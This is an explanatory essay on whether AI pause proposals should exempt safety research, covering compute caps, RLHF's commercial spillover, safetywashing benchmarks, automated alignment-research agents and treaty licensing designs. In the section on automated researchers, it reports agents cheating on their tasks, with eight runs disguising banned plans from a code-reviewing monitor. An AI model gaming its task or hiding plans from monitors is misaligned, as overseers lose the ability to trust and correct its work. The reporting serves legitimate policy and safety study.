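# Safety-Research Exemptions in AI Pause Proposals and the Risk of Loopholes

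## What a pause would stop and why safety research raises a problem

A pause on frontier AI development is a halt, for a fixed or indefinite period, to training AI systems beyond a stated limit. "Frontier" systems are the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and a handful of companies build them. Campaigners and researchers have called for a pause since 2023, mostly because they think developers are learning to build powerful systems faster than anyone is learning to control them. Most of these advocates want research on control to continue during a pause, but some of that research involves training large AI systems, the activity a pause forbids. Anyone who drafts a pause therefore has to decide whether to include a safety exemption, a rule that lets safety research exceed a limit that applies to other work.

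### What a pause limits

A pause mainly targets training runs, the computations that produce or change a model's parameters (the numbers, often many billions, that determine how it responds). Pretraining builds the model from a huge body of text and other data. Post-training adjusts it, for instance by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens behaviour that scored well. A pause can cover both stages or only pretraining.

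Drafters measure the size of a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and a compute cap is a legal limit on the FLOP that a run may use. According to the notes in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips take about a week to perform $10^{22}$ operations. That is roughly $10^{15}$ operations per second for each chip. An inspector who knows how many chips a data centre holds and how long they ran can multiply those numbers by the rate per chip to calculate the most FLOP the run could have used.

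Limiting total training compute is attractive partly because compute is, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) puts it, a key determinant of what a model can do. But compute is a proxy for capability, and MIRI's drafters admit that they would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the finished system.

A fixed compute cap becomes a worse stand-in for a limit on AI capability over time. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a compute cap will not halt AI development by itself, because better data and algorithms keep improving the models. Suppose the cap is $C$, and let $a(t)$ be the efficiency of the best training methods at time $t$, relative to the day the pause began. A developer who trains at the cap then gets a system that would have required $C \cdot a(t)$ of compute on the first day. If efficiency doubled every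 year (a round number, for illustration), a fixed cap would after three years allow systems that once needed eight times the legal limit. A regulator can lower the cap to $C/a(t)$, if somebody can estimate $a(t)$, or can try to slow the growth of $a(t)$ itself.

Slowing AI development means restricting research as well as training runs. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime in which states would prohibit training above a threshold and restrict research that raises general-purpose capabilities or advances distributed training. Distributed training splits one run across separate groups of machines, which could help a developer escape monitoring.

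Some proposals also cover a third activity, a company's internal use of its finished models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Carried far enough, this leads to a system that designs and develops its own successor, which Anthropic says has not happened and is not inevitable. A cap on new training runs would not restrict this work. A company could spend the whole pause using its best existing model to search for more efficient training methods, then resume training with a much larger $a(t)$. According to Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, whether to curb this use of AI is now the biggest question in the debate over deliberately slowing AI.

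### Capabilities research, safety research and safety evaluation

Capabilities research is work meant to make AI systems do more, or do the same things with less computation. For example, a training method might match the performance of last year's model with half the FLOP.

Safety research aims to make AI systems controllable, predictable or harmless. In one interpretability programme that Finke describes, researchers try to break a model's computation into distinct concepts, or "features", and list them completely enough to explain the model's outputs. Most advocates of a pause want to speed up alignment research, the part of safety research that tries to make a system's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend.

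A safety evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, to find dangers. Finke recounts a case in which developers gave well-rewarded testers a fixed time to make a protected model produce harmful content. Over 3,000 hours in total, no tester succeeded on all ten test cases, though many succeeded on some. The developers then opened the test to the public, and within five days several people had succeeded on all ten.

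That evaluation trained no new frontier model, and much interpretability work studies existing models, so a compute cap would not affect either. A problem arises when a safety researcher wants to train a model above the cap, use a restricted method, or run a model that the pause keeps out of use. The problem is harder to solve because a technique developed for safety can also make a model more useful and easier to sell, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did.

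### Two ways to get the exemption wrong

If a safety-research exemption is too narrow, researchers cannot run the experiments that would make later systems safer, and development resumes after the pause with the same gaps in knowledge and perhaps better hardware. If it is too broad, developers can relabel the work they wanted to do anyway as safety research and continue frontier development. A badly drawn rule can have both faults, excluding an outside academic who cannot fill in the forms while admitting a company with a large legal department.

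A regulator who wrongly refuses an experiment can allow it the next year, but one who wrongly allows an experiment cannot make a training method it revealed secret again. This difference favours a narrow exemption when the pause is long. When the pause lasts only months, delaying a safety experiment by a year amounts to banning it, which strengthens the case for a broader exemption.

### Two proposals from 2023

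The two best-known early proposals also differ on how long a pause should last. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the halt to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act. By early May the letter had 27,565 signatures.

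The signatories wrote that they did not mean "a pause on AI development in general". Nine days later, in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff confirmed that other research and systems already on the market could continue. Laboratories were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols under independent audit, and research was to turn to making existing systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal". Customers also pay for accuracy, the first item on that list. The letter contains no safety exemption for models larger than GPT-4, so a researcher who needed one would have had to wait, while everyone else could go on improving algorithms below that threshold.

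Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, replied within days in the TIME magazine article *Pausing AI developments isn't enough* (2023). He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted states to shut down large chip clusters, track every such chip sold, and cap training compute, lowering the cap over the years to offset more efficient algorithms.

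His plan would let training continue below that falling ceiling. It had no separate exemption for safety research, and closing the large clusters would probably also have hampered research on the largest existing models. He considered one exception, for AIs trained solely on biology and biotechnology problems, without text from the internet and not to the point where they start talking or planning. He would have dropped it immediately if it complicated matters even slightly.

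Yudkowsky guessed that making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more, at least half the sixty-odd years the field had needed to reach its capabilities at the time. On that estimate, the months an exemption might save matter little. The Future of Life Institute's staff also expected the necessary reforms to take longer than six months, but they hoped the pause would start the work, and for that purpose it matters what researchers can do early in the pause.

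### The case for an exemption and the case against

Supporters of giving safety researchers access to large models argue that some failures appear only at scale, so tests on small models can be falsely reassuring. *The Checklist*, a plan for AI safety written from inside Anthropic, states a strong form of this premise, that the company's ability to do safety work "depends in large part on our access to frontier technology". Suppose a control method has a one-in-four chance of failing with each new generation of models. The chance that it still works after three generations is $0.75^3$, or about 42 per cent, and researchers who cannot train the later models have no direct way to find out. The argument has force, but it comes from a company that sells frontier models, and it justifies staying at the frontier in general as much as it justifies an exemption during a pause.

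The way a pause ends gives another reason to exempt safety research. If it ends on a set date, developers can simply prepare for that date. Finke rates a fixed time limit low on accuracy, meaning it is a poor measure of whether the danger has fallen, and rates progress in preparedness, which includes safety research, high. Two of the conditions he sketches would require somebody to present a model above a stated capability threshold that either resists all attempts to draw out harmful content or has fully explainable outputs. If that threshold lies above what the cap allows, nobody can meet the condition without an exemption. The 2023 scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* also depends on continued research. Developers stop certain research and development whenever a model fails a set of safety evaluations and resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds, so somebody has to keep studying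 the dangerous model in between.

Opponents first question the motives of the organisations that would use an exemption. Finke expects organisations with an economic stake in frontier AI to put substantial effort into satisfying any condition for relaxing the limits, whatever the condition was meant to achieve, and they would surely treat an exemption the same way. Such distrust already exists. When Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the world should have the option to pause so that alignment research could keep up, a blogger observed in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) that a halt would be convenient for a company whose revenue kept coming in while its competitors stopped.

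Yudkowsky wanted China to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage, and China would not see that if an American laboratory were training giant models "for safety". He also thinks that if a first attempt with superhuman systems fails, nobody will be left alive to learn from it, which would make the exempted experiment itself the hazard. Theft is another risk, since a model trained by a safety team is as useful to a thief as any other. *We're not ready*, an essay that is itself sceptical of calling for a pause now, notes that a stolen model could become more dangerous later through post-training, so even models slightly larger than today's add to the risk.

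Opponents also doubt that alignment research needs larger models. In the discussion beneath *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay against pausing, a commenter called that claim "suspect". Neither side has settled the question. If the failures that matter already appear in models below the cap, a pause needs almost no exemption. If they do not, a pause without an exemption could end before researchers have studied the hardest questions.

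### Four ways to draw an exemption

An exemption can turn on declared purpose, size, place or permitted method.

Under an exemption by declared purpose, a developer states that a training run serves safety, and a reviewer accepts or rejects that claim. This would admit exactly the work people want if reviewers could verify purpose, but they can't determine it from a FLOP count, and the applicant always knows more about it than they do. Yudkowsky's biology exception began as a purpose rule, but he immediately added limits on the training data and on what the system could do.

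A limit on training size avoids the question of motive if it lets anyone train below it for any reason, as in the 2023 open letter. Giving safety researchers a higher limit than everyone else makes purpose matter again. MIRI's drafters begin monitoring at $10^{22}$ FLOP, a level that a hobbyist would not reach by accident. They think models of that scale have appeared innocuous so far, but warn that algorithmic research could change this. As algorithmic efficiency $a(t)$ grows, developers can train more capable models under the same limit. A size limit also prevents researchers from studying failures that appear only above it.

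A place rule confines exempted work to a declared facility that inspectors can enter. The most ambitious version is a single global AI project, with everyone else still under the cap. Finke thinks this would let the parties balance development against safety research, but would take perhaps unprecedented coordination and could create a body more powerful than some of the states that founded it. Guards can keep a model's parameters inside a building, but they can do much less to stop staff from using what they have learned elsewhere.

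Method-based rules list which activities are allowed and which are prohibited, regardless of the size of the training run. They might allow testing of existing models but prohibit distributed training. The Future of Life Institute's staff cited a precedent in biology, the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, where scientists and officials prohibited certain experiments and wrote rules for doing the others safely. Experts must keep a list of methods current, and it works poorly for methods that advance both safety and capabilities.

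### From proposals to company decisions

These distinctions became practical in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their own work, choosing what to halt mainly by its size. In August OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, according to SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that the pause could guide how later safety concerns are handled, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Later in the year Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reported that it continued smaller-scale research and development. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted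 the industry to slow down but called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in an essay quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

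## How a safety method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, improved commercial models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known example of safety research that improved a commercial product. Researchers developed it to make AI systems do what people intend, and OpenAI's alignment team later adapted it to the language models the company was selling. If a reviewer had asked those researchers about their purpose, they would have honestly answered that it was safety.

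### How the method works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns people's comparisons of answers into a training signal. People can usually tell which of two answers is better, even though nobody can write a formula for a good answer.

People first compare answers that a language model gave to the same prompt. Developers then fit a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. They assume that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_0$ with probability

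$$P(y_1 \succ y_0) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_0)}}.$$

*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this family of methods, uses the same rule for clips of behaviour, adding up the scores within each clip. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to minimise $-\ln P$ for the choices people made. If the two answers score 2 and 1, the model predicts that people will choose the first 73 per cent of the time. The loss is 0.31 if they choose the first and 1.31 if they choose the second, and the larger loss makes the fitting procedure adjust the scores more.

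In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers that score higher. Nobody has to read these answers, so a modest number of human comparisons can guide a lot of training.

### From Atari games to ChatGPT

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tested the idea on Atari games and simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips and chose the better one in each pair. The clips were one to two seconds long, according to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019). The agents learned the tasks without access to the game score or any other reward function, and people gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agents' interactions. About an hour of human time was enough to teach some complex new behaviours.

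In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Paul Christiano (2023), the lead researcher, explained that he had wanted a working basic version so that researchers could start fixing the method's deeper problems. He recalled that before 2017 most researchers he talked to took no interest in those problems because they thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He expected the problems to be serious, since people find it hard to judge the consequences of an action, and a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to correct. His first attempt with language models, in mid-2017, did not look good enough to scale up. A larger team under Geoffrey Irving finished OpenAI's first such project in 2019, and some of its members went on to apply the method to products.

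In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built InstructGPT from GPT-3 and hired 40 contractors to supply training data. The contractors wrote example answers for the model to imitate, then ranked outputs to train a reward model. Imitation training used about 13,000 prompts, the reward model about 33,000, and reinforcement learning about 31,000. Raters preferred the tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred the tuned model 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

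Some of the gains clearly improved safety. On tasks where it should have used only the text supplied, InstructGPT made up facts in 21 per cent of answers, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Bias hardly changed. The tuned models at first did worse than GPT-3 on several academic tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and removed most of it by adding some of the original pretraining objective back into training.

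A compute cap would not have restricted any of this. Customers who wanted instructions followed got more from an RLHF-trained model a hundred times smaller, so for them the efficiency term $a(t)$ had jumped. For someone who wanted a French text translated, it had stayed the same or fallen slightly. Whether RLHF counts as capabilities research therefore depends on the test, and RLHF did best on the test closest to what OpenAI's customers were paying for.

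### Safety gain or capabilities gain

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Two months later, Christiano defended his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback against people in the safety community who thought it had done more harm than good by making AI systems more useful and profitable.

Christiano argued that researchers can't work productively on harder alignment problems until they have implemented the basic solutions, and that more ambitious schemes, such as having AI systems debate each other before a human judge, use the same technical parts. He thought the harm was limited because imitation of good examples worked nearly as well as RLHF, other developers would have adopted RLHF anyway, and slower progress now would mean a more abrupt catch-up later. He guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought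 powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

A critic replied beneath the post that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research. He doubted that others would have developed RLHF as quickly, since Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to set up its own RLHF pipeline in the year and a half after GPT-3. Christiano answered that people were reacting to a free chat window and to progress they had missed since GPT-3, and that a version trained only by imitation would have had much the same effect. Later in the thread he estimated the speed-up from releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks.

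InstructGPT's results don't settle this, because the 85 per cent figure compares an untuned model with one trained using the whole procedure, including imitation. Both men accepted that the researchers had meant to do safety work. They disagreed about what would have happened without that work, even after the product was on the market. A reviewer judging an application in 2017 would have had to make the same estimate from a paper about Atari games.

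Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, wrote that improving it is not automatically alignment research, and that a project needs an argument to justify it, showing that it addresses an important failure.

### Measuring the overlap

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) define safetywashing as a developer presenting a general improvement in capability as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, they tried to measure which safety benchmarks make this easy, rather than argue about labels.

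Ren and colleagues scored 26 chat-tuned models on a dozen capability benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to reduce each model's scores to a single number, which captured about 71 per cent of the variation between models. They then ranked the models by that number and by each safety benchmark, adjusted so that a higher score means a safer model, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. For comparison, pairs of capability benchmarks correlate at 67.5 per cent on average, and the researchers treat anything below 40 per cent as low.

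| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of stated confidence, by Brier score | MMLU questions | 95.5% |
| Questions on long texts, used in research on supervising stronger AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people would prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
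| Even-handed decisions across social groups | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Reliability of stated confidence, by calibration error | MMLU questions | 20.1% |
| Resisting automatically optimised jailbreaks | GCG | −28.4% |
| Ethical conduct in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

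Scores on about half of the benchmarks correlated closely with capability. MT-Bench, which measures something close to what RLHF optimises, correlated with capability more closely than capability benchmarks correlate with one another.

The two rows on stated confidence use the same questions and differ only in the formula. If $C$ is the confidence a model states and $p(C)$ is how often it is right at that confidence, the Brier score is the sum of two terms:

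$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p(C)-C)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[p(C)(1-p(C))\big].$$

The left-hand term is the squared calibration error, the gap between stated and real reliability. The right-hand term shrinks whenever the model becomes more accurate. A developer who reported the Brier score could therefore show a "safety" gain just by training a larger model, and readers could not tell this from the description of the research.

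These numbers describe how scores differ between models, mostly because of scale, so they are of limited use to a regulator judging what a particular technique does to one model. Across models, preference ratings and academic scores rise together, but InstructGPT's preference ratings rose while some of its academic scores fell. Researchers can isolate a safety method's effect by holding the model fixed when they test it, but Ren and colleagues think that norm is too weak because developers drop it once a benchmark becomes popular. A compute cap would partly enforce the norm by stopping developers from raising scores with larger training runs, though they could still raise them with better algorithms.

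Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, so scaling will not fix it, and research on it overlaps little with capabilities work. But researchers may need large models to study such a problem, so those whose work best deserves an exemption may also be the most likely to request one above the cap.

### AI agents as alignment researchers

In 2026 the question shifted from training methods to using AI to do the research itself. Anthropic and its fellows programme, which funds outside researchers, began to publish experiments in which AI agents do alignment research. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), published in March, described an agent that, with little human help, trains models to reduce failures such as sycophancy and political bias, and two larger experiments followed.

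Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reported a test on weak-to-strong supervision, an open problem in which a weak model teaches a stronger one, as people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each given a different vague starting direction, then worked for five days, sharing findings and code, and reached 0.97. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

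That result holds for one dataset and two small open models. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while their second-best made coding worse. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, and it gained half a point, which was within the noise. The agents cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted, such as finding shortcuts to the answers that bypassed the weak teacher. Anthropic chose a problem with a single objective score, and says most alignment problems are not so neat.

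In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the test to ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks, power seeking and sycophancy. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip and checked its score, repeating this process for up to 48 hours. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or use benchmark data, and another copy of Claude read their code before it ran. The best methods closed between 26 per cent (for sycophancy) and 96 per cent (for reward hacking, meaning exploiting a flawed measure of success) of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. The gains carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

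The comparison with humans is weaker than the headline suggests. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to submit ideas on seven of the ten failures, and they submitted 30 in total. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, against an average of 20 per cent for six human researchers, though it interprets this more as a way to divide the work than as a contest. These results are good evidence that agents can cheaply search for solutions to a well-measured problem, but they provide little evidence about problems without a benchmark.

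### Whether this work advances automated AI research

The agents propose a method, train a model, read the score and try again, and this loop works whether or not the score measures safety. Anyone with the code could substitute a capability benchmark, and Anthropic has released the code for both experiments so that others can build on it. Wen and colleagues point out that the agents' logs, which record failed ideas as well as successes, are useful training data for future research agents. Anthropic also chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because a general solution could help train agents to do vaguer research tasks, such as scoping a project, which would help other research as well as alignment.

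IFP, a US think tank, cited the 97 against 23 per cent result in a 2026 policy report as evidence that AI systems are acquiring research taste, the ability to pick experiments worth running, and that companies are therefore moving towards automating AI research in general. The report proposes that governments encourage companies to move staff and computing into safety research once automated research crosses a risk threshold. Alignment agents would count as both automated research and safety research.

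Chen and colleagues also ran a trial that comes close to what pause advocates fear, in which a model did part of the post-training of its slightly more capable successor. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. The work was on safety, but it replaced a stage of development that a company has to finish before it can sell a model, using far less data.

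A pause based on training compute would not restrict the small-model experiments. Thirty minutes on a chip that performs $10^{15}$ operations per second uses $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, so the 1,601 methods the agents proposed would have used at most about $2.9 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP in total. MIRI's proposed monitoring threshold is more than three times that. Only a limit on using finished models for AI research would cover this work, and it would also cover the alignment agents.

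The danger may be modest. The April method failed to transfer to a production model, and Chen and colleagues expect harder alignment failures to need long, expensive experiments, so agents may speed up capabilities work more than alignment work. But this last point gives regulators a reason for concern, because if agents are better at problems with quick, clear scores, an exemption that lets companies build research agents for safety will help capabilities research most.

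### Which safety work overlaps least, and how a regulator could tell

On this evidence, the safest candidates for an exemption are tests of finished models, defences against jailbreaks, and methods that remove dangerous knowledge from a model, which make the model less capable when they succeed. Work on sycophancy and on how models behave, rather than what they know about ethics, comes next. Training on human preferences overlaps heavily with capabilities research, and so does scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems stronger than their supervisors. Benchmarks for scalable oversight have correlations of 78 and 89 per cent with capability. Ren and colleagues did not measure interpretability, anomaly detection or the search for hidden backdoors, because those areas had no well-established benchmarks. Anyone drawing up a list of approved methods, such as the one MIRI's drafters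 want, would have to use judgement to classify these areas.

A regulator could check an individual project by fixing the model and the training compute and measuring capability before and after. Chen and colleagues already reject a method if the trained model does clearly worse than the original on any of three tests, covering general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following, but they accept a method that makes the model clearly better. A company has no reason to object to gains, but a regulator would need to reject large gains as well as losses. It would also have to choose the tests itself, because the result can depend on them. InstructGPT, for example, would have passed a check based on reading comprehension and translation but failed one that asked customers which model they preferred.

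Other parts of the August design would suit an inspector. Each agent had to describe its method before it saw any results. One monitor compared that description with the code, and another checked the code against the rules. Approval applied only to that exact code, so any edit required a new review. Chen and colleagues still found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 runs, and in eight of those the agent tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. None of the eight reached the top three on its leaderboard, but a company with money at stake would try harder to get around the review.

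Even a good before-and-after test covers only the model being tested. Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments would have passed, because they trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. But the published method was used to train ChatGPT five years later.

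## Treaty drafts that license each large run or exempt one international laboratory

Christiano and colleagues needed no one's permission for their 2017 experiments, but several draft treaties from 2023 to 2025 would restrict large training runs. Some would require a license for each run above a threshold, which an agency would grant on evidence of safety, whatever the run is for. Others would prohibit everyone except one international laboratory from exceeding the threshold.

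### Licences for individual runs

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants all UN member states to sign a treaty creating an AI safety agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. New training runs above a set size would need the agency's approval, and PauseAI suggests a threshold of one billion parameters. That threshold would have covered even the small 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model that raters preferred to GPT-3.

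The test is much stricter for general-purpose systems more powerful than GPT-4, which developers may train only if their safety "can be guaranteed". A system falls into this class if it has more than $10^{12}$ parameters, uses more than $10^{25}$ FLOP in training, or is expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. Ten thousand H100 chips at full speed would reach $10^{25}$ FLOP in about twelve days. PauseAI says nobody should ever train such systems if the alignment problem turns out to be unsolvable.

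*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that spreads the decision across a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test frontier models in Britain, the United States, Japan and several other places. The institutes would set and revise the threshold and decide how to count compute. Scholefield and colleagues suggest no figure, and the proposals they review start regulating anywhere from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP.

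A developer above the threshold would have to give the institutes, or other public auditors, access to the model's inner workings at intervals during training. It would also need security and management audits, which accredited private firms could carry out. The institutes would have to be convinced that the model posed no unacceptable risk from loss of control, another malfunction or misuse. If they decided it did, the state concerned would have to make sure development stopped. Scholefield and colleagues explicitly reject an exemption for an international research institute.

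Whether safety researchers need a licence can depend on how the institutes count compute. Experts disagree about whether a threshold should cover only pretraining or post-training as well. One 2023 proposal would count all the compute in a model's history, including the training of the base model and of any model that generated its data. Under that rule, retraining an existing frontier model on a few thousand examples would count as a run above the threshold. Claude Sonnet 5's alignment work on an early Opus 4.8 would have needed a licence, even though it used very little new compute. If the institutes counted only new compute, that work would not need a licence, but neither would post-training that used little compute and made the model more dangerous.

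### How a safety experiment could get a licence

Suppose a team has a method for detecting deception that works on small models, and wants to test it on a model ten times larger than any that exists. The team cannot show beforehand that the larger model is safe, because the run is meant to help determine that. PauseAI's rule, read literally, would require the agency to refuse the run. Researchers would have to obtain their safety guarantee from work below the threshold.

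Finke describes an agenda by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro in which researchers extract algorithms from a network's parameters, write safety requirements in a form that a computer can check, and prove that the algorithms meet them. Much of this work could start on small models. But Finke says only that such proofs could "conceivably" rule out harmful output, so they are still far from something an applicant could submit for a license. And if some failures appear only in large models, researchers would have to anticipate them without seeing them.

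The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is easier for applicants to satisfy because the institutes ask whether the risk is acceptable, rather than requiring a guarantee, and test the model during training. A team could therefore start training, submit the partly trained model for testing, and continue as long as the results were reassuring. The institutes may also ask for a safety case, a structured argument in which the developer identifies hazards, works through risk scenarios and assesses its precautions. A safety team could base that argument on containment, by keeping the model off any network, limiting access to a few staff and deleting the parameters afterwards. The draft does not discuss containment, but it does not rule out this argument.

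It is less clear whether an institute could judge such a case. The UK's institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. If so, strict institutes would refuse many harmless runs. They would probably also refuse some of the most useful safety experiments, such as training a model to deceive so that researchers can practise catching it, because that model would be designed to fail its audit.

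Institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country, because the work needs security clearances. China has no official institute, though researchers have identified five Chinese organisations that share the functions of one. In practice, a government body would often judge its own country's laboratories, and a rival state might see a licence for a "safety" run as a favour to a national champion. PauseAI's single agency would avoid this if every state accepted its rulings.

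Both designs also ignore how a run's results could reduce later risk. Let $p$ be the probability that a run causes a catastrophe, and let $\Delta$ be the amount by which its results would reduce the probability of a later one. A regulator minimizing total risk would approve the run when $p < \Delta$, but under a fixed limit $L$, the regulator approves it when $p < L$. Suppose a run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe and its results would cut later risk by one percentage point (both numbers are invented). The benefit is a hundred times the risk, yet a limit of 1 in 100,000 would block the run.

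A rule that counted $\Delta$ would be easy to abuse, since applicants would exaggerate it and nobody can measure it. Even $p$ is mostly guesswork. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can set a goal of less than one chance in 10,000 per year that a reactor core suffers damage, because engineers have long experience of how reactors fail. As *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* points out, AI systems are too new and change too fast to calculate risk this way. A fixed limit may therefore be the best an agency can do, but it would give safety research no priority over commercial work. It might even put safety research at a disadvantage, because a company with a product to sell can afford a longer safety case.

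### One laboratory above the cap

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) argue that testing a finished model comes too late. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches people across most intellectual work.) They want a single international laboratory to be the only organisation in the world allowed to train advanced AI. Everyone else would have to stay under a cap on training compute, which they suggest setting at $10^{24}$ FLOP, and cloud-computing companies would block larger runs.

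The laboratory would begin with models at about GPT-4's level and try to build equally capable ones that are provably safe. It would slowly move to more capable models if it succeeded, or stop and wait for new evidence if it failed. GPT-4 was the largest kind of model at the time, so the laboratory would have used its exemption from the first day.

The consortium would use the exemption for more than safety research. Hausenloy and colleagues expect it to produce scientific breakthroughs from narrow systems first and later, if general-purpose systems prove controllable, tools that could automate a large part of the economy. Member states would share the gains, which gives them a reason to join. The consortium would therefore pursue, slowly and under supervision, the same project that the cap forbids to others, and a state that wanted AGI never to exist would have no reason to support it.

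In the companion policy paper *Taking control*, Miotti (2023) proposes a "danger threshold" below the cap, above which companies would have to give regulators affirmative evidence of safety. They might show, for instance, that they understand how the system reaches its conclusions, that it cannot deceive people on its own initiative, or that breaking its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. Miotti concedes that experts do not know how to show affirmative safety.

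The consortium would also set both thresholds for everyone else. Finke warns that some organisations may try to keep limits in place even after safe development becomes possible, and a laboratory with a legal monopoly would be an obvious candidate.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), which followed a month later, contains no consortium. It keeps the two thresholds, but Article II obliges states to prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of any system above $10^{24}$ FLOP, for civilian or military purposes, without exception. (Scholefield and colleagues credit Akash Wasil as co-author of the treaty and the policy paper.) Because the ban covers possession and use as well as new training, it would have made GPT-4 illegal, along with safety evaluations of it, which a cap on training alone would allow.

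The treaty sets the danger threshold at $10^{21}$ FLOP, which one H100 chip passes in under twelve days. An academic who ran one such chip for two weeks would therefore have to show that they were following appropriate safeguards, which might include outside audits and a probabilistic risk assessment. MIRI's drafters later set the threshold for monitoring alone at $10^{22}$ FLOP.

Article VI restores part of the consortium. States promise to negotiate an agency whose main job is verification, but which would also research "highly powerful artificial intelligence systems" to learn how to control them. The agency could lift the cap once it had compelling evidence that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI. But Article II does not permit the agency to have a model above the cap, so it would have to collect that evidence from smaller models or from theory. The negotiators would need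 to settle whether the agency could exceed the cap.

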